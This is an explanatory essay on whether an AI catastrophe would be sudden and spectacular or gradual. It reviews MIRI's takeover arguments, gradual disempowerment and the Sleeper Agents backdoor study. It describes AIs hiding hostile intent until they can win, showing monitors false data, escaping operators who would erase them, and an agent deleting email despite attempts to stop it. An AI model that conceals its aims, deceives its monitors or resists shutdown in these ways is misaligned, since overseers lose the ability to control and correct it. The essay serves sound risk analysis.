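# Would an AI Catastrophe Be Spectacular or Boring?

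## The question and the argument behind it

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently ruin the prospects of the people who survive. They disagree about what such a disaster would look like. Some expect a sudden disaster caused by technology nobody has seen before. Others expect familiar weapons and human mistakes to cause it, or expect a gradual decline without any sudden disaster. The answer affects whether people would have time to react and which dangers they should be working on now.

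Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, described a sudden catastrophe in "AGI Ruin" (2022). In the passage, which the critical reply *Contra EY* quotes, an AI's molecular machinery builds artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and the elements in the air. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, get into human bloodstreams and hide there until a timer runs out, when everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second.

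An AI catastrophe could also unfold over several decades without any spectacular event. In this scenario, firms that let AI systems make their decisions outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Wages fall, governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, and politicians have less and less reason to care what citizens want. The economy keeps growing, but eventually humans can no longer steer the institutions that once served them, and some may struggle to afford food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario like this, which does not require any AI to plot against anyone.

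### Terms

*Powerful AI* means an AI system, or a group of them, that could defeat or displace humanity as a whole if it tried, whatever its actual aims. *Misalignment* means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A *takeover* happens when AI systems seize control from humans against their will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason misalignment might lead to takeover, which is that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world that they fully control.

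In *gradual disempowerment*, the slower alternative, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone having to seize power. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), active loss of control occurs when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control occurs when people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems.

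An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often forget the second half. The forum post *Levels of Doom* points out that "doom" can mean either extinction or disempowerment, and that this ambiguity confuses arguments. Someone who expects humans to survive under AI rule may dismiss a case for extinction, although much of it would also apply to loss of control.

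The *point of no return* is the moment after which humans can no longer prevent the catastrophe, whether or not they know it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which counts control as lost once regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The point of no return is reached only when regaining control becomes impossible. A *warning incident* is a real but survivable harm from AI that could alert people to a larger danger before that point. *Salience* is how readily something draws and holds attention, regardless of its importance.

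In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. *Decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt, overwhelming event. *Accumulative* risk is the possibility that many smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". That definition seems to rule out a slow catastrophe, but a slow loss of control also has a point of no return, and that moment is in one sense decisive even if nobody notices it.

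### Bangs and whimpers

The contrast between loud and quiet endings predates current AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted existential risks into four classes. He took his terms from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper.

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
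- In a *crunch*, human life continues, but something permanently stops humans from developing into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater capacities and longer lives.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity comes about, but only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

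Bostrom put superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, in two of these classes. He ranked it fourth among the bangs in his rough order of probability, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. His shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

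Bostrom's whimpers are quiet catastrophes, but they fit gradual disempowerment poorly, because a whimper starts from a posthuman civilisation, whereas gradual disempowerment starts from present-day firms and ministries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) therefore has some reason to call gradual scenarios a new class within the literature on AI. But Bostrom had already described the general idea of a quiet catastrophe in 2002, and he warned then that near-term choices might set civilisation on a track towards a whimper long before anyone could see where it ended.

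### The argument in four premises

People often infer from an AI's power that whatever it did would be visible. They tend to do this in passing, and no well-known text sets out the full argument. The following version is a reconstruction and is not taken from any particular author.

1. An AI able to destroy the world has extraordinary abilities.
2. If it destroyed the world, it would use those abilities visibly.
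3. What is extraordinary is salient.
4. What is salient gets noticed and acted on.

It would follow that people would notice an AI catastrophe in the making and act on it.

The premise about abilities looks close to true by definition, and parts of the standard case for AI risk support it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, summarizes that case and lists "ultra-powerful capabilities" in areas like technology design and strategic scheming as one way superhuman AI could rapidly destroy humanity. But the definition of powerful AI also covers groups of systems, and it covers AI that could displace humanity as well as AI that could defeat it. Millions of systems that were each somewhat better and cheaper than a human employee might qualify. Their combined ability would be extraordinary, even though someone watching any one of them work might see nothing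 remarkable.

The step from having abilities to using them visibly is harder to defend. Strategic scheming is one of the abilities that make the AI so dangerous, and a good schemer can hide what it is doing. So the more extraordinary we expect the AI's abilities to be, the less we can rely on seeing them. The AI might also win without needing its most astonishing skills.

The claim that extraordinary things attract attention is mostly safe, provided that people can perceive them and recognise them as extraordinary. Slow change is harder to recognise as extraordinary. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and in one of their scenarios it gradually falls towards zero. The total change would be unprecedented, but in any single year a household might mainly notice that the economy was doing well.

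The last premise requires people to notice a sign, work out what it means, agree on a response and carry it out, all before the point of no return. Bostrom doubted that this would work for dangerous nanotechnology. He wrote that democracies would find it hard to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the stakes, but could not wait for one "because it might itself be the end".

### What "impressive" and "boring" run together

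The reconstruction sounds more convincing than it should because "extraordinary" changes meaning partway through. It first describes *impressive means*, methods that display abilities far beyond those of humans. When the argument turns to salience, the word naturally suggests a *dramatic course*, a catastrophe that is visible, sudden and violent. The conclusion depends on *early visibility*, signs that people can see and understand while they can still change the outcome. A scenario can have any one of these properties without the others.

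"Boring" is just as ambiguous, because it has been used for both sudden and slow disasters. When Bostrom introduced good-story bias, the tendency to overrate scenarios because they make good stories, his example of "the boring scenario" was humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. He meant that it would make a dull film. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) applies the word to indirect disasters that grow out of social weaknesses, often over long periods.

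Existing classifications of AI risk do not settle whether a catastrophe would be spectacular or boring. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and describes each by seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether the path from cause to effect is linear. None of the seven covers whether anyone would foresee the loss of control.

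Two further scenarios help to distinguish the properties. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay sceptical of rogue superintelligence, raises the possibility that AI in autonomous nuclear strike technology could behave unexpectedly. According to the essay, such accidents are more likely with "flawed, not-so-intelligent" systems than with brilliant ones, and could kill millions. Whether a nuclear war would end humanity's prospects is a further question. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, AIs only slightly above human level work with human sympathisers on a supervirus. Progress is slow, and some of the work appears in public blog posts. The people who care lack the power to stop it, while those who could are busy, persuaded that the worry is overblown, or helping.

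| Scenario | Impressive means | Dramatic course | Early visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bacteria kill everyone at once (Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Contra EY*) | Yes | Sudden and violent, but with no time to watch | No |
| Faulty AI sets off a nuclear strike (Noema) | No | Yes | Partial: people know the hazard, but not the hour |
| AIs and human helpers develop a virus in the open (*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*) | No | Yes, once the virus spreads | Yes, and people fail to act |
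| Smaller harms pile up until a shock brings collapse (Kasirzadeh) | No | Only at the end | Partial: the harms are plain, their sum is not |
| Humans lose influence step by step (Kulveit and colleagues) | No | No | Disputed |

The hidden bacteria scenario weakens the argument most, because no other scenario involves greater abilities or gives less warning. AI Impacts interprets Yudkowsky's scenario as a catastrophe that could come "completely without warning". It also objects that, in something like today's society, an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. If so, the AI would have to arrange replacements for human labour beforehand. People might see those preparations, but they could easily mistake them for ordinary automation.

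More familiar weapons do not guarantee that people would notice in time either. The post *on thinking about ai risks concretely* collects the endings of several well-known stories. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, people become collectively certain that an automated economy is working against their survival, but by then it is too well defended for them to stop it.

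All of these stories were invented to make a point, so they show only that the properties can occur separately. They don't show how often that would happen in reality, which is a much harder question.

### Two practical conclusions

People can take the argument as reassurance that we would see a catastrophe coming, so we can wait for signs. They can also draw a quite different lesson, that we should shift attention to the undramatic case because the dramatic one attracts it anyway.

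The argument from spectacle is reassuring only if every step holds and the warning arrives in time. It relies on a catastrophe being conspicuous, whereas a similar argument relies on AI developing slowly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers who argue that a sudden takeover is unlikely because developers will build advanced AI gradually, learning at each stage and adding controls. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in a passage that *on thinking about ai risks concretely* quotes, describe the conclusion that we could "wait for clearer empirical signs", absent "an abrupt, unanticipated takeoff". Someone who expects gradual development has no obvious reason to think that an abrupt catastrophe would give any warning.

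Reallocation can hold even if reassurance fails, because it relies on a different kind of salience. The scenario has to grip people who imagine it today, years before anything happens. Yudkowsky's bacteria are an unforgettable idea, even though nobody would see them if the scenario came true. Someone can therefore deny that we would see a strike coming and still think that it gets more than its share of attention.

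The closest published argument to this lesson comes from Liu and colleagues, who suggest that "boring apocalypses" may be the more endemic problem and may undercut successes against "more spectacular risks". Their reasoning differs, though. They object that researchers concentrate on single events with a direct path to extinction and neglect the weaknesses that let smaller shocks do terminal damage. They do not claim that spectacular risks will be dealt with without special effort.

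That claim needs its own support, since a frightening idea can attract attention without leading to useful work on the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* keeps its discussion of AI takeover short on the ground that other writers have already covered the subject well, which is an example of reallocation in practice. Yet the same passage calls takeover risk "much more neglected than it should be", despite the increasing attention it gets.

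## The case that a powerful AI would use astonishing means

Yudkowsky's bacteria scenario is part of a larger argument he has developed with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades. They expect that AI companies, on their present course, will build a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. It would be better than people at science, engineering and strategy, so it would have options nobody had thought of, and it would not use them until it expected to win. If they are right, an AI catastrophe would probably involve impressive means, but hardly anyone would see them coming.

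### Options that humans have not thought of

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't". He calls a strategy "magic" if we could see it and still not understand why it worked. He compares the AI's strategies to an air conditioner shown to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study the complete design without understanding why cold air came out, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

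A superintelligence's advantage over humans depends on the field. Yudkowsky allows that it might be unable to beat a human at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, but he expects it to win in complicated areas that humans understand poorly. His main example is the human mind. So "magic" could include extremely effective persuasion, which might look like ordinary conversation to an observer.

In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to its views, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Such a nation would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat us through better technology, as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

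However, new technology usually requires physical tests as well as thinking time. MIRI accepts this but argues that a fast thinker can get by with fewer tests. Software developers try out several designs a day, whereas designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. To a mind running at 10,000 times our speed, every physical test would be slow. MIRI infers that a superintelligence would favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment.

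This is the most direct reason MIRI gives for expecting strange technology. It assumes only that the AI is in a hurry, not that it wants spectacle. Its strength depends on how much a mind can learn without experiments. The published research on molecular machinery comes from many laboratories with different equipment, and it may not contain enough information to simulate a working molecular factory. Building one might take dozens of intermediate steps, each requiring physical labour that thinking can't replace.

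Yudkowsky replies to such doubts that people have underestimated AI here before. Critics used to question whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer, and he notes that this objection became rarer after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. That is a fair reply to this objection, but predicting a molecule's shape is only one of the problems someone would have to solve to build self-replicating machinery, and success on one is only weak evidence about the others.

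### How far they claim to know the method

Yudkowsky presents the bacteria as a "lower-bound model" rather than a prediction of what an AI would do. He means that a superintelligence should do at least as well as a plan that a human has already thought of, because it could use that plan or find something better. This lower bound holds only if the plan would work, though some other method might succeed even if it wouldn't.

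He makes the same distinction with chess in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Nobody can predict exactly how a person would lose to Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, because anyone who could predict all its moves could play just as well. But it is easy to predict that Stockfish would win. *The Problem* applies the distinction to superintelligence and concedes that predicting exactly what one would do "seems impossible today".

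The chess analogy is more convincing about an AI's moves than about whether it would win. We can be confident that Stockfish will win because it has a long record of winning games in which both sides start with equal pieces. No AI has a record of winning conflicts with humanity, and humans would start such a conflict in control of nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. MIRI thinks the real world favours the AI even more than chess does, because it offers many more kinds of attack. But the real world also contains many more things that a planner can't observe or calculate, so we can't tell from chess how large a lead in intelligence an AI would need to win.

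Yudkowsky and Soares are equally careful about method in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from a fictional company and destroys humanity. The review in Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, notes the book's caveats that the story is only an example. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", because a story can be very unlikely as a whole even if every step is plausible. To take an invented example, a story with ten independent steps that are each 80% likely has a probability of about 11%.

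They also chose the story partly for readability, and say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they expect the true future to be "deeply strange", and that their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Someone in 1925 would have had similar trouble believing an accurate description of life today.

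In one of the alternative openings they list, AI progresses gradually, businesses rely on it more and more, and people patch the problems as they arise. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs become able to cut humanity out if they coordinate, and nobody has to notice. So even the writers most closely associated with sudden catastrophe think that the decisive moment might go unnoticed, and that familiar, incremental technology could lead up to it.

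*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* says that the exact inventions are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the limits of what physics allows. The ending it explains includes machines that take stars apart for fuel. These are impressive means in some sense, but the prediction mostly concerns what a superintelligence could do eventually. An AI might reach those limits only after it had taken control, and might have taken control with something much simpler.

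They are confident in the outcome because they think many different paths lead to it. That makes it hard to refute them by attacking one scenario, and they say themselves that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book. However, having many paths supports their conclusion less if all the paths share a requirement. Suppose every path needs factories and power supplies that can run without people. If the AI can't get those secretly, every path fails.

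The outcome is less certain than the book's title suggests. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, by the same authors, doesn't claim certainty and compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. MIRI's research leadership still puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. A review of the book in Lawfare, a law and security publication, treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

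### The selection argument

Humanity has survived plagues, wars and collapsing empires, and most attacks on any large society fail or do limited damage. If an AI does destroy humanity, we should therefore suspect that it was unusually capable, just as a detective who finds an empty bank vault suspects an expert, even if amateur burglars are much more common. This argument doesn't depend on MIRI's account of superintelligence.

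A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100,000 worlds each build one AI system. In 90% of them, the system is modest and has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In the other 10%, it is very powerful and has a 10% chance.

| System | Worlds | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| Very powerful | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

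Very powerful systems cause 1,000 of the 1,090 catastrophes, or about 92%, although only a tenth of the worlds have such a system. But if the chance that a modest system causes a catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 2%, modest systems cause 1,800 catastrophes, and the share caused by very powerful systems falls to about 36%.

Modest systems are nine times as common in this example, so very powerful systems cause most catastrophes only if each is more than nine times as likely to cause one. That requires the chance for modest systems to be below about 1.1%. Someone closer to MIRI's view could instead raise the chance for very powerful systems. If it were 90%, very powerful systems would account for about 83% of catastrophes, even with the chance for modest systems at 2%.

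So the argument doesn't establish how dangerous modest systems are, and people disagree about that. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, the researcher Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of only human ability could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. The selection argument would then be right that the cause was powerful, but the power would belong to the group, and no single system would have to be exceptionally capable.

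The calculation also ignores the order in which systems are built. Each imaginary world has only one system, but in the real world people will presumably build modest systems before very powerful ones. If the modest ones had a 50% chance of causing a world-ending catastrophe before anything stronger existed, very powerful systems could cause at most half of all such catastrophes, however deadly they were.

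A catastrophe is evidence of weak defences as well as of a strong attacker. For example, a government that had connected AI to its weapons without proper safeguards might be vulnerable to a system that a more careful government would survive. So any estimate of the attacker's ability depends on how well we expect the world to be defended at the time of the attack.

Finally, a powerful cause need not use impressive means. Suppose very powerful systems used impressive means in half the catastrophes they caused, and modest systems never did. Impressive means would then appear in about 46% of catastrophes in the first version of the example and about 18% in the second. Most catastrophes could therefore involve unimpressive means even if nine in ten had a very powerful cause. To infer impressive means from a powerful cause, we need to know how a powerful planner would choose among the methods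 available to it.

### What a planner would find cheap

Yudkowsky's TED talk contains a good argument against spectacle. He expects an AI to find strategies and technologies that kill people quickly and reliably, not to attack with "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes". Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish will sacrifice its queen if that wins the game, but it doesn't favor a brilliant sacrifice over a dull exchange of pawns that would win just as surely.

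A planner of this kind would care about cost, speed and the chance of failure. It might be able to invent an extraordinary weapon but have no reason to build one, because existing weapons would be enough. Even the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is partly conventional, since its futuristic machines deliver a natural poison that scientists already know.

The easiest means aren't always ordinary, though, because what is easy depends on what the planner can do. A modern soldier uses a rifle because it is convenient, but it would still astonish a medieval opponent. If a superintelligence already had advanced molecular machinery for other purposes, using it might take less effort than hijacking an army. I think this is the best reply available to MIRI. The answer then depends partly on when the AI acts, because it has to rely on what humans have built until it develops tools of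 its own.

The AI's choice of means also depends on how reliable the attack must be. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks that killing everyone would be easier than guarding against this indefinitely. An attack that left a few million survivors with working computers might therefore not be enough. An AI that only wanted control of governments and factories could accept a much less thorough method.

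In a reply under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the small amounts of resources involved count against Soares's argument. He guesses that killing humans would increase a superintelligence's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that protecting itself against them would use almost none. If so, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the benefits of killing them. Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, largely because AIs might be fighting each other, or might be too weak to neutralise humans more gently.

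This weakens the case that a more powerful AI would be more violent. Christiano thinks a weaker AI has more reason to kill people, since it can't easily control them, and a stronger one can leave them alone without losing much. Soares replies that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He adds that his post only concerns an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. They disagree about how likely that indifference is, and working out what an attack would require wouldn't settle that disagreement.

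An AI could also kill everyone without planning an attack. MIRI suggests that self-replicating industry could spread so fast that its waste and heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within months. The people living through this would find it dramatic, but the AI's goal would be to build factories, and the deaths would be a side effect. Even if an AI that set out to kill people would prefer methods that took few resources, that preference tells us little about a catastrophe of this kind.

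### Why it would hide until it could win

According to the argument from surprise, an AI that expects resistance will avoid open hostility until resistance is useless, because hostility gives people a reason to shut it down. *The Problem* says that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and would make itself undetectable or indispensable until it could strike decisively or secure a position that nobody could challenge.

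An AI could be indispensable without being hidden. If it ran the power grid and the banks, everyone might know about it and many people might distrust it, but switching it off could be too disruptive. It would need to conceal its intentions, but it wouldn't have to hide how much power it had.

Yudkowsky has described what "slow motion doom" would look like if an AI planned in this way. The AI conceals every hostile action while its chance of success climbs from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. It strikes only when the extra certainty is no longer worth the wait. The delay might be very long for the AI, because it thinks so fast. Humans might be doomed for a week without noticing anything, and then all die within a few seconds. He favors scenarios in which the attack is nearly instantaneous, because a visible attack would give somebody the chance to do something unexpected.

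A less impressive AI could also follow this strategy. MIRI says that even relatively unintelligent humans can usually lie low and behave well until they get an opportunity. The argument from surprise therefore also applies to conquest by ordinary weapons, provided the AI can plan ahead and knows people are watching.

Testing may not solve the problem. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI first faces a real choice about seizing power when it expects to succeed, and by then the experiment is no longer safe. MIRI compares earlier tests to watching a candidate for high office play a board game to see whether they would abuse power. Yudkowsky adds that training an AI against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly makes those thoughts rarer and partly makes them harder to detect.

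The evidence that MIRI cites for this is more limited than the theory. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and clumsily calculated when to lie so that the company would release it. This shows that hidden behaviour can survive testing. But the researchers supplied the instructions, so the experiments don't show how often an AI would form such a plan by itself, or how well it could keep one secret for years.

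Waiting also carries the risk of losing the opportunity to act. Suppose, in another invented example, that an AI has a 60% chance of winning if it acts today and a 95% chance if it acts in a year. It does better to wait if the risk of losing its opportunity during that year is below about 37%. If waiting would only raise its chance from 95% to 99%, the risk must be below about 4%. Yudkowsky's patient AI can wait for tiny improvements in its odds because almost nothing threatens it in the meantime.

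Most AIs would probably be in a weaker position. Their developers might replace them within months, and a rival system with different goals might get ahead. An AI in that situation could have good reason to act even if it would probably fail, as Yudkowsky accepts. In his account, a young AI that expects its operators to erase it might try to escape early and be caught. He also thinks an AI would more likely than not start plotting before it realised it should hide the plot, and during that time its operators could see what it was doing.

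He doubts they would make good use of it. He expects them to find excuses for continuing, or to train away the visible plotting and take its disappearance as a sign that the AI has become safe. But he acknowledges that by concentrating on predictable endings he may miss messier events that happen earlier. Many impatient, imperfect AIs could cause several such events before any system was able to wait for certainty.

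## The case that ordinary means or plain incompetence would be enough

Sceptics often ask how a computer program without arms or legs could kill everyone. An answer that relies on molecular machinery may make them more sceptical, because it replaces one thing they can't picture with another. Some people who worry about AI give a duller answer. They think drones, viruses and hacked computers would be enough for a good strategist, or that human carelessness would cause much of the damage.

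This argument covers AI systems of very different strengths. A superhuman AI might choose familiar weapons. An AI only slightly better than people might win because people defended themselves badly. An AI worse than a competent professional might do terrible damage if people put it in charge of something important, but we can infer little from that about how a powerful AI would behave.

### Conquest with familiar weapons

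The argument for conquest by known means is that a superhuman AI's advantage would lie in strategy. Drones, cyberweapons and engineered viruses would need only modest improvements to kill people in huge numbers. No human can use all of them together against every government at once.

One scenario starts inside an AI company whose managers rely on an AI adviser they don't fully understand. They keep the adviser secret to protect the lead it gives them over competitors. The AI then breaks into rival companies and puts copies of itself into their systems, so that people think they are dealing with several independent AIs. Companies build useful robots on its advice, and countries automate their industries and armies for fear of falling behind. By the time the AI attacks, the experts monitoring it are looking at false data. The computer worm Stuxnet is a small precedent, since it damaged Iranian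 centrifuges while showing technicians normal readings.

In this scenario, killing people is easier than replacing their labour beforehand. Replacing it could take twenty years, so the scenario doesn't depend on a sudden leap in technology.

If this is right, a powerful AI could kill people with ordinary weapons such as drones, but it would still need astonishing abilities to deceive people beforehand without being noticed. No intelligence agency has secretly controlled all its rivals for years, and an AI that managed it would be far beyond human ability.

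The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is one of the main historical analogies for an AI defeating humanity by ordinary means. The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and more resistance to disease, and they won through attacks and sieges, despite several setbacks. These few advantages were enough to bring down a delicately balanced political order.

The analogy to Cortés supports the claim that a small force can win without inventing anything new. But most of his soldiers were indigenous allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders without anyone planning it. An AI could recruit human allies, but it couldn't count on an accident as helpful as smallpox. The Spaniards also survived a disastrous retreat from the Aztec capital in 1520 and came back the following year, whereas humans who caught an AI trying to seize power might not give it another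 chance.

The conquest also wasn't boring for the Aztecs. Only the Spaniards were familiar with guns and horses, and the people of the capital lived through a months-long siege. The analogy makes it more plausible that an AI could win by means it finds unimpressive, but it gives us no reason to expect a quiet catastrophe.

Chimpanzee numbers have fallen steeply over the past century because people cleared forests, hunted them and spread disease. Nobody planned to wipe them out, and much of the killing broke human laws. This shows that a more capable species can ruin a weaker one without much effort. However, humans already controlled the land, and chimpanzees never had a way to switch us off. The comparison with AI therefore describes what might happen after AI had gained a similar advantage, but doesn't explain how AI would gain it over the people who own the power stations.

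The example of chimpanzees somewhat weakens Christiano's argument that a slight preference for keeping humans alive might be enough to save us. Many people would prefer chimpanzees to survive, and this hasn't protected them well. But sparing a forest can be expensive for a poor farmer, whereas Christiano argued that sparing humanity would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

### Handing over the controls

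MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that an AI would get its initial advantage from people voluntarily handing over the controls, because they connect the best available AI to anything that makes money or saves lives. The essay is part of a series in which individual writers give their own views, so it isn't MIRI's official position.

If developers keep giving AI access to real systems, the first AI strong enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy, because the strongest system is also the most useful. In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to manage the cooling of its servers and cut cooling energy by 40%. Developers have since given their models internet access and let them run code, often with little supervision, though safety researchers once debated whether advanced AI would be kept on isolated machines with a single text channel.

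The essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that have equally good AIs. One firm has a team study every trade the AI recommends, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI trades better than people, the firm that skips the checks can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

This example assumes that the AI is already reliable. A firm that trusted an unreliable one could go bankrupt before its cautious rival lost any business. Laws can also change the incentives. Airlines, for example, gain nothing by skipping maintenance if regulators then ground their planes. And a developer might keep its strongest system to itself for a while, so that system wouldn't be running power grids yet.

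MIRI's essay calls the common reply that we could turn everything off "a fabricated option", meaning that it is physically possible but politically unrealistic. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A shutdown to stop a dangerous AI would last longer, cost more and require rival countries to agree.

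A tribute is weak evidence of what people would do if they were afraid. When COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks. But people were already dying, and the governments didn't all have to act at the same moment. An AI that could copy itself might survive in any country that refused to join a shutdown.

Shutting down AI also does more harm as AI improves. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, anyone who proposes removing the AI seems to be proposing 100 deaths a week. If 1,000 hospitals depended on AI in this way, a one-year shutdown would cause about 5.2 million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, it would still save more lives than it took, on average, if it removed a risk of extinction greater than about 0.07%. But the patients would certainly die and their families would know why, while experts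 would still be arguing about whether the risk was real.

Companies might also misread the warnings they do get. In another scenario, AI systems start with dull jobs like customer service and gradually take on research, finance and military planning. Developers penalise deception whenever they catch it, and managers make the mistake Yudkowsky expects, treating the fall in known incidents as proof of safety. An employee objects, but the tools for examining the AIs' reasoning are unreliable, and the managers fear that a competitor will release its own system first. Eventually AIs run companies and then countries, and humans either live under AI rule or die because they are in the way.

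The company may learn nothing from the fall in incidents. Suppose training is equally likely to make the AI honest or just better at hiding its misbehavior, and either change would bring known incidents down to zero. Then seeing zero incidents wouldn't change the odds. To learn more, the company would need a test on which an honest AI would behave differently from one that hides its misbehavior.

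The AIs in this story are powerful and take over completely, but they get most of the way there by doing ordinary work for customers who want it done. This makes the scenario a better example of takeover by unimpressive means than the secret capture of every AI company.

### Human incompetence

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* goes further and doubts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would need much skill to defeat humanity. Many takeover stories seem written to convince readers who expect people to respond sensibly, which means showing an AI beating a reasonably competent civilisation. The real one may be easier to beat, so the stories could exaggerate how capable the AI would have to be.

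The post supports this with several embarrassing incidents. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the reversed signal taught the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and found out only after the run had finished. At Meta's superintelligence lab, the director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email. It started deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Another Meta employee acted on bad advice that an internal AI agent had posted without approval, and this temporarily gave staff access to sensitive data.

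The list also includes weaknesses in Amazon's coding tools that let certain commands run without a person's confirmation, and an account from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who said he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI later fired him.

These incidents show that experts make basic mistakes with AI, including some whose job is to prevent them. They don't show how often this happens, because the post collects only failures. Most of the mistakes did limited damage, and people have less reason to be careful with an email inbox than with a virus laboratory.

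The post's stronger examples are deliberate choices, which better engineering wouldn't prevent. A company might skip a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%. A government might order a developer to switch off its safety filters to keep the country competitive. Some people might openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable, or because they prefer its goals to humanity's.

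The risk also depends on how many people could cause a disaster. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* points out that if one person's mistake is enough for a catastrophe, preventing it requires the mistake to be obvious to everyone who could make it. If 1,000 people each had an independent 99.9% chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would be about 63%.

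Incompetence might also protect us. A reader commenting on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* notes that AI development depends on chip factories, research laboratories and many other things working. A disaster caused by incompetent AI might wreck these before it killed everyone, which would stop AI progress. The commenter imagines programs that are good at hacking and fraud but bad at maintaining secure code. They fill the internet with scams, faulty software and worthless research papers until people go back to pen and paper. Chip production mostly stops, and nobody builds a stronger AI.

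This is probably the best reply to the argument from incompetence, because a weak attacker that destroys its own supplies is likely to fail before it finishes. But it works better for gradual damage than for a virus, which keeps spreading after the laboratory that made it has closed. Still, the AI's human helpers would be just as prone to mistakes as the human defenders, and a group that spends years on difficult experiments and writes about them on public blogs has many chances to fail.

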